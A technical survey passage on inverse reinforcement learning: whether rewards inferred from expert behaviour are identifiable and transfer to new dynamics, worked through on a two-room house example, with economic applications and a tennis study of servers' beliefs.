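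*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same problem geometrically and argues that passing a rank test is not sufficient in practice. For each expert, there is a set of directions in which the reward could change without affecting the expert's behaviour. The sets for two experts always share one direction, the constant shift, so the first "principal angle" between them is zero. The second principal angle measures how far apart they are otherwise. The paper proves that this second angle controls the error when the learner uses the reward in a new environment, and that larger angles give better transfer.

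In the house, the first expert stays in room 1 with probability 0.8, and after 10,000 visits a typical estimate might be 0.804. The true value gap between the rooms is 2. The table shows how much the 0.004 error changes the estimated gap if all the other numbers are exact and the learner solves the system by least squares.

| How the second expert differs from the first | Ratio of singular values | Second principal angle | Error in the value gap |
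|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay" and "switch" have swapped effects | 2 | 53° | 0.02 |
| Discount factor of 0 instead of 0.5 | 4.3 | 27° | 0.03 |
| Discount factor of 0.49 instead of 0.5 | 250 | 0.5° | 0.89 |
| Switching fails 2% of the time | 490 | 0.2° | 1.75 |

All four pairs identify the reward in theory. But with a discount factor of 0.49, the error is about 35 times as large as with 0. Since errors shrink with the square root of the number of visits, the learner would need over 1,000 times as much data to get the same error.

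Errors in the estimated dynamics cause a further problem, because they can make two identical environments look different and so pass the rank test. Rolland and colleagues give a safer version. Suppose each estimated transition matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the true one (in spectral norm), and let $\sigma$ be the second-smallest singular value of the estimated system. The true environments are certain to pass if

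$$\sigma > \epsilon\sqrt{2k}\,\max(\gamma,\tilde\gamma).$$

In the house, the right side is $\epsilon$ when the larger discount factor is 0.5. The dynamics can therefore be off by almost 0.48 if the second expert has a discount factor of 0, but by less than 0.01 if it has a discount factor of 0.49. Rolland and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to reach a given $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^2$.

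### Experts with unknown planning horizons

The learner can use differences in discount factors this way only if it knows the discount factors. Suppose it believes the first expert in the house has a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.5. The difference of 1 in the log-odds then implies a value gap of 1.25, and the learner concludes that staying in room 1 gives 0.72 more immediate reward than staying in room 2, when the true difference is 1.47. Both experts' behaviour still fits perfectly, so the learner cannot detect the mistake from the data.

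In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study experts who share a state-only reward but have different, unknown discount factors. One of their examples is weaning intensive-care patients off ventilators, where teams may share a goal but differ in how much they prioritise immediate changes. They show that if the assumed discount factors are wrong, either no reward explains the soft-optimal experts' behaviour or exactly one does (up to a constant), and it may not be the true reward.

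Having more experts may help, because each adds a whole policy's worth of data but only one unknown, its discount factor. In experiments with more than two experts, Yao and colleagues found that only a small set of discount factors was compatible with any reward, but they did not prove that this holds in general.

They also extended Ng and Russell's margin rule to several deterministic experts. If the learner adds up the margins, it can assign the same discount factor to experts who behave differently. Those experts can then differ only in states where their actions are equally good. The improved method finds the states where a shared reward can make each expert's action strictly better than the alternatives, then maximises the smallest margin in those states. It searches over discount factors in an outer loop and solves a linear program for the reward at each step.

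### Choosing environments for a deterministic expert

Two environments are rarely enough to identify a deterministic expert's reward, because each of the expert's choices shows only that one option is at least as good as another. But a learner that can design the environments can collect a series of these comparisons. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two sources of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity is in the reward's scale and an added constant, which are only a choice of units. The remaining ambiguity is experimental, and the right environments can remove it.

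Their algorithm first finds the best and worst states. It pairs the states and lets the expert either stay in one state of a pair or move to the other. One environment can contain many such pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates. The algorithm then compares each remaining state with a gamble between the best and the worst. Suppose the best room has a reward of 1 and the worst has 0. The expert can stay in a third room forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best room with probability $p$ and otherwise to the worst. If the expert stays when $p=0.5$ but gambles when $p=0.75$, the third room's reward is between 0.5 and 0.75. Each further environment halves this interval, for all the remaining states at once.

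With $d$ states, the algorithm needs on the order of $\log(d/\epsilon)$ environments to estimate every reward to within $\epsilon$, on a scale from the worst state to the best. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, it needs about 20. The comparisons work for any expert discount factor because each option leads to a constant stream of rewards, but they can't rule out that the expert has no preferences.

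*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) adds a known reward for each task to the expert's own unknown reward. The known reward provides a unit for measuring the unknown one, which fixes its scale. In the house, we could add a known reward for each step the deterministic expert spends in room 2. If its own reward is 1 higher in room 1, it will stay there when the added reward is 0.75 but move when it is 1.25, and trying further amounts narrows the range. Only the constant shift remains unidentifiable. The same binary search can run in every state at once, so the number of demonstrations grows as $\log(1/\epsilon)$ and doesn't depend on the number of states.

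They also consider tasks that the learner doesn't choose and that might even be picked to make it fail. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than $\epsilon$. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and acts on the one at its centre. Each mistake rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the learner draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the rest. This limits the number of mistakes to

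$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon},$$

where $d$ is the number of unknown reward parameters. Amin and colleagues prove that in the worst case any algorithm makes at least on the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ mistakes, so there is a gap of roughly a factor of $d$ between the two bounds. With 10 parameters and $\epsilon=0.1$, the upper bound is about 1,060.

A limit on mistakes doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the reward. If the same task keeps coming up, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, while learning nothing more about what the person wants.

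### Choosing from a limited set

Amin and Singh acknowledge that designing arbitrary dynamics is unrealistic, so they also study a learner that has to choose from a fixed set of environments. Their greedy algorithm picks the environment that would eliminate the largest volume of candidate rewards in the worst case. If the best possible strategy can guarantee to eliminate a certain volume with $m$ environments, the greedy algorithm needs at most $m\ln(U/\epsilon)$ environments to come within $\epsilon$ of that volume, where $U$ is the initial volume of candidate rewards.

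They tested an approximate version on simulated mazes with 100 squares, where the learner chose the positions of the walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's reward was above 5, even for the best of many combinations of maze and settings. After 25 mazes, this error fell to 0.27 for the greedy algorithm, which is small enough to reliably tell a reward of 1 from no reward. The better of two methods that chose mazes at random still had an error of 0.97, which is too large for that.

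*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also selects informative environments as it goes. It infers one reward from all the demonstrations, and reports that the resulting rewards were more robust to changed dynamics than those from several other methods.

One good environment can sometimes replace several poor ones. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) considers a teacher conveying a reward built from features. The teacher can only convey what differs between the possible trajectories. For instance, if every route in a park crosses the same amount of mud, no choice of route shows how much the expert dislikes mud. The paper gives two environments where a reward taught in the first works in both, but teaching in the second leaves ambiguity that can cause failures in the first.

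*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses principal angles to build sets of environments for testing this kind of choice. In some sets, all pairs of environments are about equally different, so the choice should matter little. In other sets, some environments are much more distinct from the rest, so the learner has more to gain from choosing well.

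## When does the remaining ambiguity change predictions?

A learner doesn't need the expert's exact reward if every reward that fits the demonstrations leads to the same answer. For a soft-optimal expert, all these rewards lead to the same best policy in the original environment. They also lead to the same prediction of what the expert would do if we added a known amount to its reward for a particular action. But their predictions can differ if an action started to have a different effect, or if the expert began to care more about the future.

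### A jammed door

The stochastic expert in the two-room house stays in room 1 with probability 0.8. The three rewards from earlier, here called A, B and C, all reproduce its behaviour. Their value functions are $v=(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(4,0)$. A gives −0.223 for staying in room 1 and −1.609 for leaving it, B gives 0.777 and 0.391, and C gives 1.777 and 2.391.

Now suppose the door jams on one side, so that both "stay" and "switch" in room 1 keep the expert there. The two actions then have the same future value, so the log-odds of staying equal the difference in immediate reward, which is 1.386 under reward A and 0.386 under reward B. The predicted probability that the expert chooses "stay" is therefore 0.8 under reward A, as before, but 0.595 under reward B and 0.35 under reward C. We can't determine which prediction is right from data on the old house, however much we collect.

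This seems to contradict the shaping theorem. A and B differ only by potential shaping, which is supposed to leave behaviour unchanged under any dynamics. To get from A to B, we add $v(s)-\gamma v(s')$ with $v=(2,0)$, and this amount depends on where the expert ends up:

- 1 for remaining in room 1
- 2 for moving from room 1 to room 2
- 0 for remaining in room 2
- −1 for moving from room 2 to room 1.

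If we write the new reward in terms of outcomes, as $R(s,a,s')$, a jammed "switch" earns the extra 1 for remaining in room 1. Staying earns the same 1, so the gap is still 1.386 and the prediction is still 0.8. If we instead average reward B into a table $r(s,a)$ under the old dynamics, "switch" earns the extra 2 for reaching room 2, even though the expert no longer gets there. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover such a table once the dynamics change.

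More generally, suppose the dynamics change from $T$ to $T'$. Compared with harmless shaping under $T'$, the old table gives each action an extra reward of

$$\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[T'(s'|s,a)-T(s'|s,a)\big]v(s').$$

This is zero for any action whose effects haven't changed. For "switch" in the jammed room, it is $0.5\times(2-0)=1$, which is how much the gap shrinks.

Writing rewards in terms of outcomes doesn't determine which prediction is correct. If the expert gets 0.391 for choosing "switch" in room 1 whether or not the door opens, then 0.595 is correct. Outcome-based shaping also fails if the discount factor changes, because the added term contains the old discount factor. If the door worked normally but the expert stopped caring about the future, even the outcome-based version of B would predict 0.595.

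### Matching the data to the use

Skalse and colleagues give a general rule for deciding whether ambiguity matters. They treat a data source as a function $f$ that turns a reward into data, for example into a soft-optimal policy. A use of the reward is another function $g$, which might turn the reward into a decision. The data are sufficient for the use if, for any two rewards,

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\ \text{ implies }\ g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

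In other words, every change to the reward that the data fail to reveal must also be a change that the use can tolerate.

To apply the rule, we need to know which changes the data fail to reveal. One is shaping. Another appears when rewards depend on the next state, and Skalse and colleagues call it redistribution. It changes the rewards for individual outcomes but keeps the average for each state and action the same:

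$$\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)R_1(s,a,s')=\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)R_2(s,a,s').$$

For example, suppose a door opens half the time. An expert that gets a reward of 2 when it opens and −2 when it doesn't will act like one that gets nothing either way. If we repair the door so that it opens 90% of the time, the first expert gets an average of 1.6 per attempt and the second still gets nothing. Redistribution also allows any reward for an outcome that never happens, such as staying in room 1 of the original house after choosing "switch".

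Skalse and colleagues prove that a soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. The same is true of a Boltzmann-rational policy, which applies the softmax formula to the ordinary $Q$ instead of the soft one. An optimal policy leaves more ambiguity, because even one that uses every optimal action determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal.

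On the side of uses, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Finding the best policies tolerates more, because it only requires the same actions to stay optimal. Putting the two sides together gives the following results for the original environment:

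| Expert | Enough to find the optimal policies? | Enough to rank all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal, using every optimal action | Yes | No |
| Optimal, but may leave out actions that tie for best | No | No |

The second row has a trivial exception when there is only one state and two actions. To see why ranking fails, take the deterministic expert and suppose a robot in room 2 can either always stay or always switch. Compared with the expert, always staying loses $2\zeta_2$ and always switching loses $\tfrac{2}{3}\zeta_1$, where $\zeta_1$ is the slack for leaving room 1 and $\zeta_2$ the slack for staying in room 2. Switching is better if both slacks are 0.5, and staying is better if $\zeta_1$ is 6 instead, but the expert behaves the same way in both cases.

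The third row matters because an optimal expert might always choose the same one of two equally good actions and so never reveal the tie. The zero reward is consistent with this behaviour, but a learner that optimised the zero reward could take any action.

When the dynamics change, the guarantees fail for all three experts. Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution can give each state-action pair whose effects have changed any average reward, without altering the old data. If the effects of every action change, any policy could be optimal in the new environment. This result requires rewards that depend on the next state. Tables $r(s,a)$ have fewer free numbers, but in the jammed house, changing the one free number $v(1)-v(2)$ can make the probability of staying any value between 0 and 1.

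Other kinds of data can help, such as people's noisy comparisons between short pieces of behaviour, which Skalse and colleagues also analyse. If a person chooses between two pieces with softmax probabilities based on their total rewards, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur. That would settle the prediction for the jammed door if the reward depends only on the state and action. If the reward also depends on the outcome, the comparisons can't settle the prediction before the door jams, because they can't include a jammed "switch" until then.

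### Predictions that survive an unknown reward

Economists have studied the same problem one prediction at a time. They call behaviour after a hypothetical change a "counterfactual", although the question is interventional. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, start by writing the rewards of every action in terms of those of a reference action:

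$$r_a = A_a r_0 + b_a, \qquad A_a=(I-\gamma T_a)(I-\gamma T_0)^{-1}.$$

Here $r_a$ and $r_0$ list the rewards of action $a$ and the reference action in each state, and $T_a$ and $T_0$ are their transition matrices. The learner can compute $A_a$ and $b_a$ from the data, but $r_0$ is free. With staying as the reference action, the rewards in the house satisfy

$$r(1,\text{switch})=2r(1,\text{stay})-r(2,\text{stay})-1.86,$$
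$$r(2,\text{switch})=2r(2,\text{stay})-r(1,\text{stay})+0.47.$$

A prediction is identifiable if it is the same for every choice of the free rewards. The next table shows whether this holds for the probability that the expert chooses "stay" in room 1.

| Change | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| An extra reward of 1 for staying in room 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
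| "Switch" is no longer available in room 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| The reward for staying in room 1 doubles | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| "Switch" in room 1 no longer leaves it | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Adding a known amount to the reward is safe because the candidate rewards still differ only by shaping. Removing an action is safe for the same reason, since the remaining actions keep their old effects. Making an action useless is not safe, because a jammed "switch" is still available and the expert may choose it for its immediate reward, which the learner doesn't know.

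Predicting the effect of doubling a reward is unsafe because the size of the change depends on the reward's unknown starting level. Even the direction of the change differs among the three rewards. Under A, staying in room 1 has a negative reward, so doubling it makes the expert stay less often.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues show how this can mislead a government that plans to subsidise a percentage of firms' entry costs. Researchers can't separately identify the cost of entering a market, the fixed cost of operating in it and the scrap value a firm gets when it leaves, so they usually set one of these to zero. The model fits the original data perfectly whether they set the fixed cost or the scrap value to zero, but its predictions about the subsidy change. If they set the fixed cost to zero, operating looks very profitable, and the model needs high entry costs and scrap values to explain why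 firms don't enter more often. It then overestimates the size of the subsidy and predicts too much entry and exit. If they set the scrap value to zero instead, the estimated entry cost is too low and may be negative, so the predicted effect can have the wrong sign.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same problem in data on American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier model by Paul Scott had assumed that some costs of switching between land uses were zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested this assumption by using land resale prices as a measure of the value function, and rejected it. The original and corrected models still agreed on how much land farmers would plant after a lasting change in crop returns, because the data identify that response. But for a rise in the cost of replanting crops, similar to a fertiliser tax, the two models predicted responses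 in opposite directions.

This approach lets the learner check a prediction using the transition probabilities, without first finding the true reward, but it assumes the learner knows the discount factor and the distribution of the private shocks. Welfare needs a separate check. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that identifying how people would behave after a change is necessary but not sufficient for identifying how much better or worse off they would be.

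If a prediction isn't identifiable, the learner can still try to bound it. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, notes that only a narrow set of predictions has a single answer, and develops methods for computing the range of the others under mild assumptions. In the jammed house, suppose we know that staying in room 1 has at least as high an immediate reward as leaving. The expert must then stay with probability at least 0.5. If we also know that room 1 was worth at least as much as room 2 before the door jammed, that probability is at most 0.8. Together, these assumptions narrow the prediction to between 0.5 and 0.8 without identifying the reward.

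### Measuring the distance between rewards

A yes-or-no test doesn't measure how bad a wrong reward would be. The difference between two reward tables isn't a good measure either. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes the table a lot but leaves the ranking of policies the same. A tiny reward differs little from its negative, yet the two rank policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and Abate solve this with a family of distances called STARC (standardised reward comparison). To compute one, we first remove any differences due to shaping and redistribution. One way to do this is to pick any fixed policy $\pi$, compute its value $V^\pi$ under the reward, and replace the reward of each action by

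$$\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big].$$

We then divide the result by its length to remove differences in scale, and measure the distance between the standardised rewards. Half the straight-line distance lies between 0 and 1.

In the house, let $\pi$ be the policy that always stays. The standardised reward for staying is then 0 in both rooms. Before we divide by the length, the standardised reward for switching is −1.86 in room 1 and 0.47 in room 2 for each of A, B and C, so the distance between any two of them is 0. After the door jams, the value for switching in room 2 is still 0.47, but in room 1 it becomes −1.39 for A, −0.39 for B and 0.61 for C. The distance from A to B is now 0.27, and the distance from A to C is 0.88.

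These distances limit how much harm a wrong reward can do. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of a policy under $R_1$ and $R_2$. If $R_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2),$$

where $U$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the rewards. A small distance therefore guarantees that optimising the wrong reward loses only a small share of what is at stake. Skalse and Abate also prove a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some pair of policies really would produce a large loss. The learner can't compute its own distance from the truth, since it doesn't know the true reward. The distance is more useful for studying how far apart the rewards that fit the data can be.

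Skalse and Abate prove that if rewards may depend on the next state, two rewards that fit the old data can be as far apart as possible, at a distance of 1, after any change in the transition probabilities, however small and even for only one action. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, provided that actions have some effect on the next state.

A reward learned in one house can predict badly in a nearly identical one, because the rewards that fit the data include very large ones. Suppose the door of room 1 jams 1% of the time. Reward A still predicts that the expert will stay with probability 0.8. The reward with $v=(200,0)$ also fits the original behaviour, but it gives about 198 for leaving room 1 and 100 for staying. In the original house, the later rewards from being in room 1 offset this difference. The 1% change in where "switch" leads upsets that balance enough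 to lower the predicted probability of staying to 0.63. With $v=(2000,0)$, it falls below 1%.

### Transfer to similar environments

If we can limit the size of the rewards, nearby environments do become safe. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves this for a learner that has watched one soft-optimal expert. When the learner optimises its inferred reward in a new environment, its loss is at most proportional to the larger of two quantities. One reflects how well the inferred reward explains the demonstrations, so more data can reduce it. The other is

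$$D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max},$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between any two rewards we are willing to consider, and $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments. More data can't reduce this part. The angle is about 19° for the jammed door and 0.14° for the door that jams 1% of the time, so the second change is much safer for a given $D$.

With two experts, the same paper can guarantee transfer to any dynamics. Suppose that both experts fall short of optimal by at most $\hat\varepsilon$ under the inferred reward. The loss in a new environment is then at most

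$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\sigma\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\theta_2$ is the second principal angle between the experts' environments, and $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the problem. The angle matters because two experts whose actions barely affect where they go can fit a completely wrong reward. The paper gives an example in which the *opposite* of the true reward explains both experts almost perfectly, even though the rank test says that the reward is identifiable. In a new environment where actions do matter, the learner then pursues the wrong state.

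The guarantee is very loose. In the two-room house, the pair of experts with swapped actions has an angle of 53°, well above zero. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and runs start equally often in each room, the paper's formula still multiplies $\hat\varepsilon$ by about 4.5 million for this pair. The result is a worst-case upper limit, and the real loss may be far smaller. In simulations on a windy grid, transfer improved as stronger wind increased the angle between the experts' environments. The multiplier also grows as experts become less noisy, and the paper's proof doesn't work for fully deterministic experts.

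If we already know which environment the reward will be used in, a weaker condition may be enough. Rolland and colleagues consider the set of rewards that fit two soft-optimal experts. They prove that every reward in this set leads to the right policy in a particular third environment exactly when watching a third expert there would not narrow the set further. The learner can check this without watching a third expert, by comparing the ranks of two matrices.

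A reward can be unidentifiable but still good enough to predict behaviour. For example, no number of experts can reveal the bonus for rainy steps, but the bonus does not change behaviour, even in a wetter climate. It would matter only if the expert gained some control over the weather.

Rolland and colleagues found a similar result in their model of a firm's investments. Two environments, with productivity shocks whose standard deviations were 0.02 and 0.04, were not enough to identify the reward, but every reward that fitted both still predicted the right behaviour when the standard deviation was 0.6.

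They also prove that two experts with different discount factors in the same environment are enough to predict behaviour under any other discount factor, if some action "commutes" with all the others, meaning that taking it before or after any other action leads to the same distribution over states. An action that leaves the agent in its current state meets this condition.

These rank tests assume that the learner knows the experts' policies and all the dynamics exactly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a learner with finite data and splits its loss in a new environment into two parts. The first is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The second is a bias from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but that none of the observed environments reveals. This bias disappears only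 if the learner observes the expert in a set of environments that reveals those aspects.

The paper measured the loss in 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations in random environments with 20 states. When the ten training environments all differed from each other by about the same amount, a reward learned in just one of them had a worst-case loss of 0.18. Cycling through all ten reduced this to 0.03. Copying the expert from one environment without inferring a reward gave a loss of 0.15, which was better than inferring a reward from one environment.

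### Choosing for the worst case

Sometimes the learner has to act even though the remaining rewards disagree. According to Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and treat it as the true one. They propose making the choice whose worst possible loss is smallest:

$$\min_x\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\mathcal L(r,x).$$

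Here $\mathcal R$ is the set of rewards that fit the data, $x$ is the learner's choice, and $\mathcal L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward.

Suppose a robot has to act for the expert in room 1 of the jammed house, and we know only that $v(1)-v(2)$ is between 0 and 4. We measure its loss in discounted reward, without a bonus for randomness. Under reward A, at one end of the range, always staying is better than always switching by 2.77. Under reward C, at the other end, always staying is worse by 1.23. A robot that assumes A will always stay and could lose 1.23, while one that assumes C will always switch and could lose 2.77. Under the worst-case rule, the robot stays with probability 0.69, which limits its loss to 0.85 whichever reward is true.

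Lazzati and Metelli call this guaranteed limit the uninformativeness of the data for the given use. If 0.85 is too much to risk, the learner needs more data or stronger assumptions. They argue that this measure improves on the framework of Skalse and colleagues, which can detect when the data are insufficient but not measure how much this matters, and is hard to apply to more complicated uses.

The rule can also be applied to rewards, if the learner has to output one without knowing exactly how it will be used. The reward with the best worst case may not fit the data, because it can be a compromise between several rewards that do. This seems strange in IRL, where the aim is usually to explain the expert.

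The guarantee depends on having a bounded set of rewards, and Lazzati and Metelli restrict each reward to between 0 and 1. Without a limit on $v(1)-v(2)$ in the jammed house, every policy could lose an unlimited amount. The rule gives an unlikely reward as much influence as a likely one, so it can be too cautious for a learner with good reasons to favour some rewards over others. The minimisation may also be hard to compute. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles one use, estimating how strongly the expert would prefer one given policy to another.

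## Can an expert's preferences be separated from its beliefs?

An expert's behaviour alone isn't enough to separate its preferences from its beliefs. If the expert avoids an action, it may dislike where the action leads, or it may wrongly believe that the action leads somewhere worse. So far we have assumed that the expert knows the true dynamics, which rules out the second explanation. Without that assumption, the learner needs other information about what the expert believes or wants.

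The deterministic expert in the two-room house leaves room 2 and then stays in room 1. If its beliefs are accurate and its reward depends only on the room, it must like room 1 at least as much as room 2. But suppose it gets 2 for each step in room 2 and 1 for each step in room 1, and believes that leaving room 1 or staying in room 2 would drop it into a pit worth 0. Under these beliefs, staying in room 1 is worth 2 and leaving is worth 1. From room 2, switching is worth 3 and staying is worth 2. The expert therefore acts exactly as before, even though it prefers room 2. It never makes either move that it believes leads to the pit, so it never learns that there is no pit.

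The two explanations predict different responses to information. If we convinced the expert that there was no pit, it would move to room 2 and stay there, but an expert that really preferred room 1 would carry on as before.

### Every belief fits some reward

A soft-optimal expert's odds don't solve the problem. Let $B(s'|s,a)$ be the chance that the expert gives to reaching $s'$ after taking $a$ in $s$. The reward formula for a soft-optimal expert becomes

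$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}B(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

This formula holds for any transition probabilities, whether or not they are correct. So for every belief and every value function $v$, some reward reproduces the policy exactly. For example, the stochastic expert leaves room 1 on 20% of its visits. With $\lambda=1$ and $v=(2,0)$, its reward for leaving is 0.39 if it knows that the door works, and −0.61 if it thinks the door never opens.

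The ambiguity is large because the policy supplies far fewer numbers than there are unknowns. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the policy supplies $n(k-1)$ numbers. There are $nk$ unknown rewards and $nk(n-1)$ unknown beliefs, because each state-action pair has its own distribution over next states. On a grid of 25 squares with four moves, 75 policy numbers have to determine 100 rewards and 2,400 beliefs. This leaves the learner 2,425 numbers short, compared with 25 when the expert's beliefs are accurate and the learner can get them from the recorded next states.

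### The same problem in decision theory

Decision theorists met this problem in a simpler form. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave a set of axioms for choices between bets. Anyone whose choices satisfy them acts as if maximising expected utility. The theory assigns that person a unique probability for every event, but only by assuming that a prize has the same utility in every state of the world.

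Suppose someone is indifferent between winning $10 if it rains tomorrow and winning $10 if it stays dry. The usual inference is that they give rain a probability of one half. They might instead give it a probability of one third and value a dollar twice as much in the rain, when they need a taxi. For a bet that pays $x$ dollars if it rains and $y$ if it doesn't, the two accounts give

$$\tfrac12\,x+\tfrac12\,y \;=\; \tfrac13\big(\tfrac32\,x\big)+\tfrac23\big(\tfrac34\,y\big).$$

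Both sides are equal for every $x$ and $y$, so we can't tell which account is right from choices between such bets. The axioms' requirement that the person rank prizes in the same order whatever the weather doesn't rule out either account, because in both, more money is better in the rain and in the dry. In general, we can replace the probability $p(s)$ of each state with another positive probability $q(s)$, multiply the utility of every prize in that state by $p(s)/q(s)$, and leave every choice unchanged.

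The expert's $Q$ weights the value of each outcome by the probability the expert assigns to it. If rewards can depend on the next state, we can replace the expert's beliefs with others that give positive probability to the same outcomes, then adjust the reward for each outcome so that its probability times its value stays the same.

### What richer choices can reveal

A common reply is that observing a wider range of a person's choices can restore identification. Duraj (2018) proves a result of this kind in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*. In the model, a person's beliefs and tastes can both change at random from one occasion to the next. The observer sees how often the person picks each option from many menus, and which state of the world then occurs.

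One of Duraj's examples is an employer who hires fewer applicants from one group than from another, although applicants from both are equally likely to do the job well. Suppose, for illustration, that the true chance of success is 50%, a success is usually worth 10 to the employer, and a failure costs 10. An employer who thinks the disfavoured group succeeds only 40% of the time expects to lose 2 on each hire from it. So does an employer who knows the chance is 50% but values this group's successes at only 6. Neither hires from this group, so we can't tell them apart from their hiring decisions.

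A different menu can tell the two employers apart by having each choose between a prize if the applicant succeeds and the same prize with a known 45% chance. The first employer takes the known chance and the second bets on the applicant. This works only if the prize is worth the same to the employer whether or not the applicant succeeds, an assumption Savage's theory also needed. Duraj makes the same assumption, but mentions a 2017 result by Jay Lu that overcomes the problem of state-dependent utility by combining a person's preferences before they receive a signal with their choices afterwards.

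Duraj's result also requires that the menus vary widely without affecting what the person privately knows, and that the person can't influence which states occur. Under these conditions, the observer can also test whether the person's beliefs are accurate. If they are, then across the occasions when the person picks a given option, each state should occur as often as the beliefs behind that choice imply on average. If the frequencies don't match, the observer can recover both the mistaken beliefs and the true probabilities.

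Ordinary demonstrations don't meet these conditions. The expert has the same actions available, with the same consequences, each time it returns to a state, and its actions help determine what happens next.

### Assuming that beliefs are accurate

The usual assumption of rational expectations sets $B$ equal to the true dynamics $T$, which supplies all $nk(n-1)$ missing numbers. Some methods make this assumption implicitly. Rawat and Rust point out that "model-free" IRL, which learns from recorded transitions without estimating $T$, still treats those transitions as what the expert expected.

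Behaviour can't refute rational expectations unless we also restrict the reward, since some reward fits the policy whatever the dynamics are. If we do restrict it, behaviour can refute the two assumptions together, but we don't know which is wrong. For example, no reward that depends only on the room can explain the stochastic expert's choices if its beliefs are accurate. One response was to let the reward depend on the action as well as the room.

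We could instead keep the simple reward and give up the accurate beliefs. Suppose each step in room 1 is worth 1.86 more than a step in room 2, and the expert believes that the door won't open from room 2. In room 2 it then expects the same result from either action, so it chooses each half the time. In room 1 it stays 80% of the time, because it thinks that it could never return. If it learned that the door works, it would head for room 1 on 72% of steps from either room, whereas an expert with accurate beliefs would already know this. The mistaken belief fits the choices perfectly, but it is implausible in an expert that leaves through this door half the time. Mistakes are more plausible about actions that the expert rarely or never takes.

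Economists have found restrictions that allow a more useful test. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* reviews a method for firms that have to anticipate what their rivals will do. It uses an exclusion restriction, typically a variable that affects a rival's profits but not the firm's own. If the firm responds to that variable, the response must come from its beliefs about the rival, so an observer can test whether those beliefs are accurate. If the observer also has reliable estimates of the beliefs at two values of the variable, both beliefs and payoffs are identifiable. The researchers found that Burger King's beliefs were biased, and that assuming otherwise made competition look substantially less important than it was. Identification depends on excluding the variable from the firm's own payoff, which has to be justified by knowledge of the industry.

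The same survey describes how An, Hu and Xiao (2021) identify beliefs in problems with a deadline by assuming that payoffs and believed transition probabilities don't change over time. Only immediate payoffs matter at the last decision, so differences between late and early choices are evidence about what people expect their actions to lead to. In problems without a deadline, An, Hu and Xiao need the stronger assumption that people have accurate beliefs about at least one state variable.

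### When the reward is known: professional tennis

If we know what an expert wants, we can ask which beliefs would make its choices sensible. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) does this for servers such as Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic. A server who wants to win the service game aims each serve to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. The relevant beliefs are about how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely the server is to win the rally if it does.

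The researchers first estimated these chances from recorded matches, without assuming that servers choose well. The state included the score, whether it was a first or second serve, and the directions of the last two first serves. A server who mixes directions optimally must have the same chance of winning the game with each direction, because otherwise using the best one more often would improve the server's chances. The researchers rejected this equality for most of the pairs of players they studied.

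If Nadal had always chosen the best direction against Djokovic, and Djokovic had not adapted, Nadal's chance of winning a service game would have risen from 71% to about 92%. Small errors add up over a game. For example, a server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins about 62% of games.

To find out why such good players chose badly, Anderson and colleagues fitted three models. In the first, servers maximise their chance of winning the current serve; in the second, the current point; and in the third, the whole game. For each model, they estimated the beliefs that best explained the serves, assuming that players chose optimally apart from a small random element.

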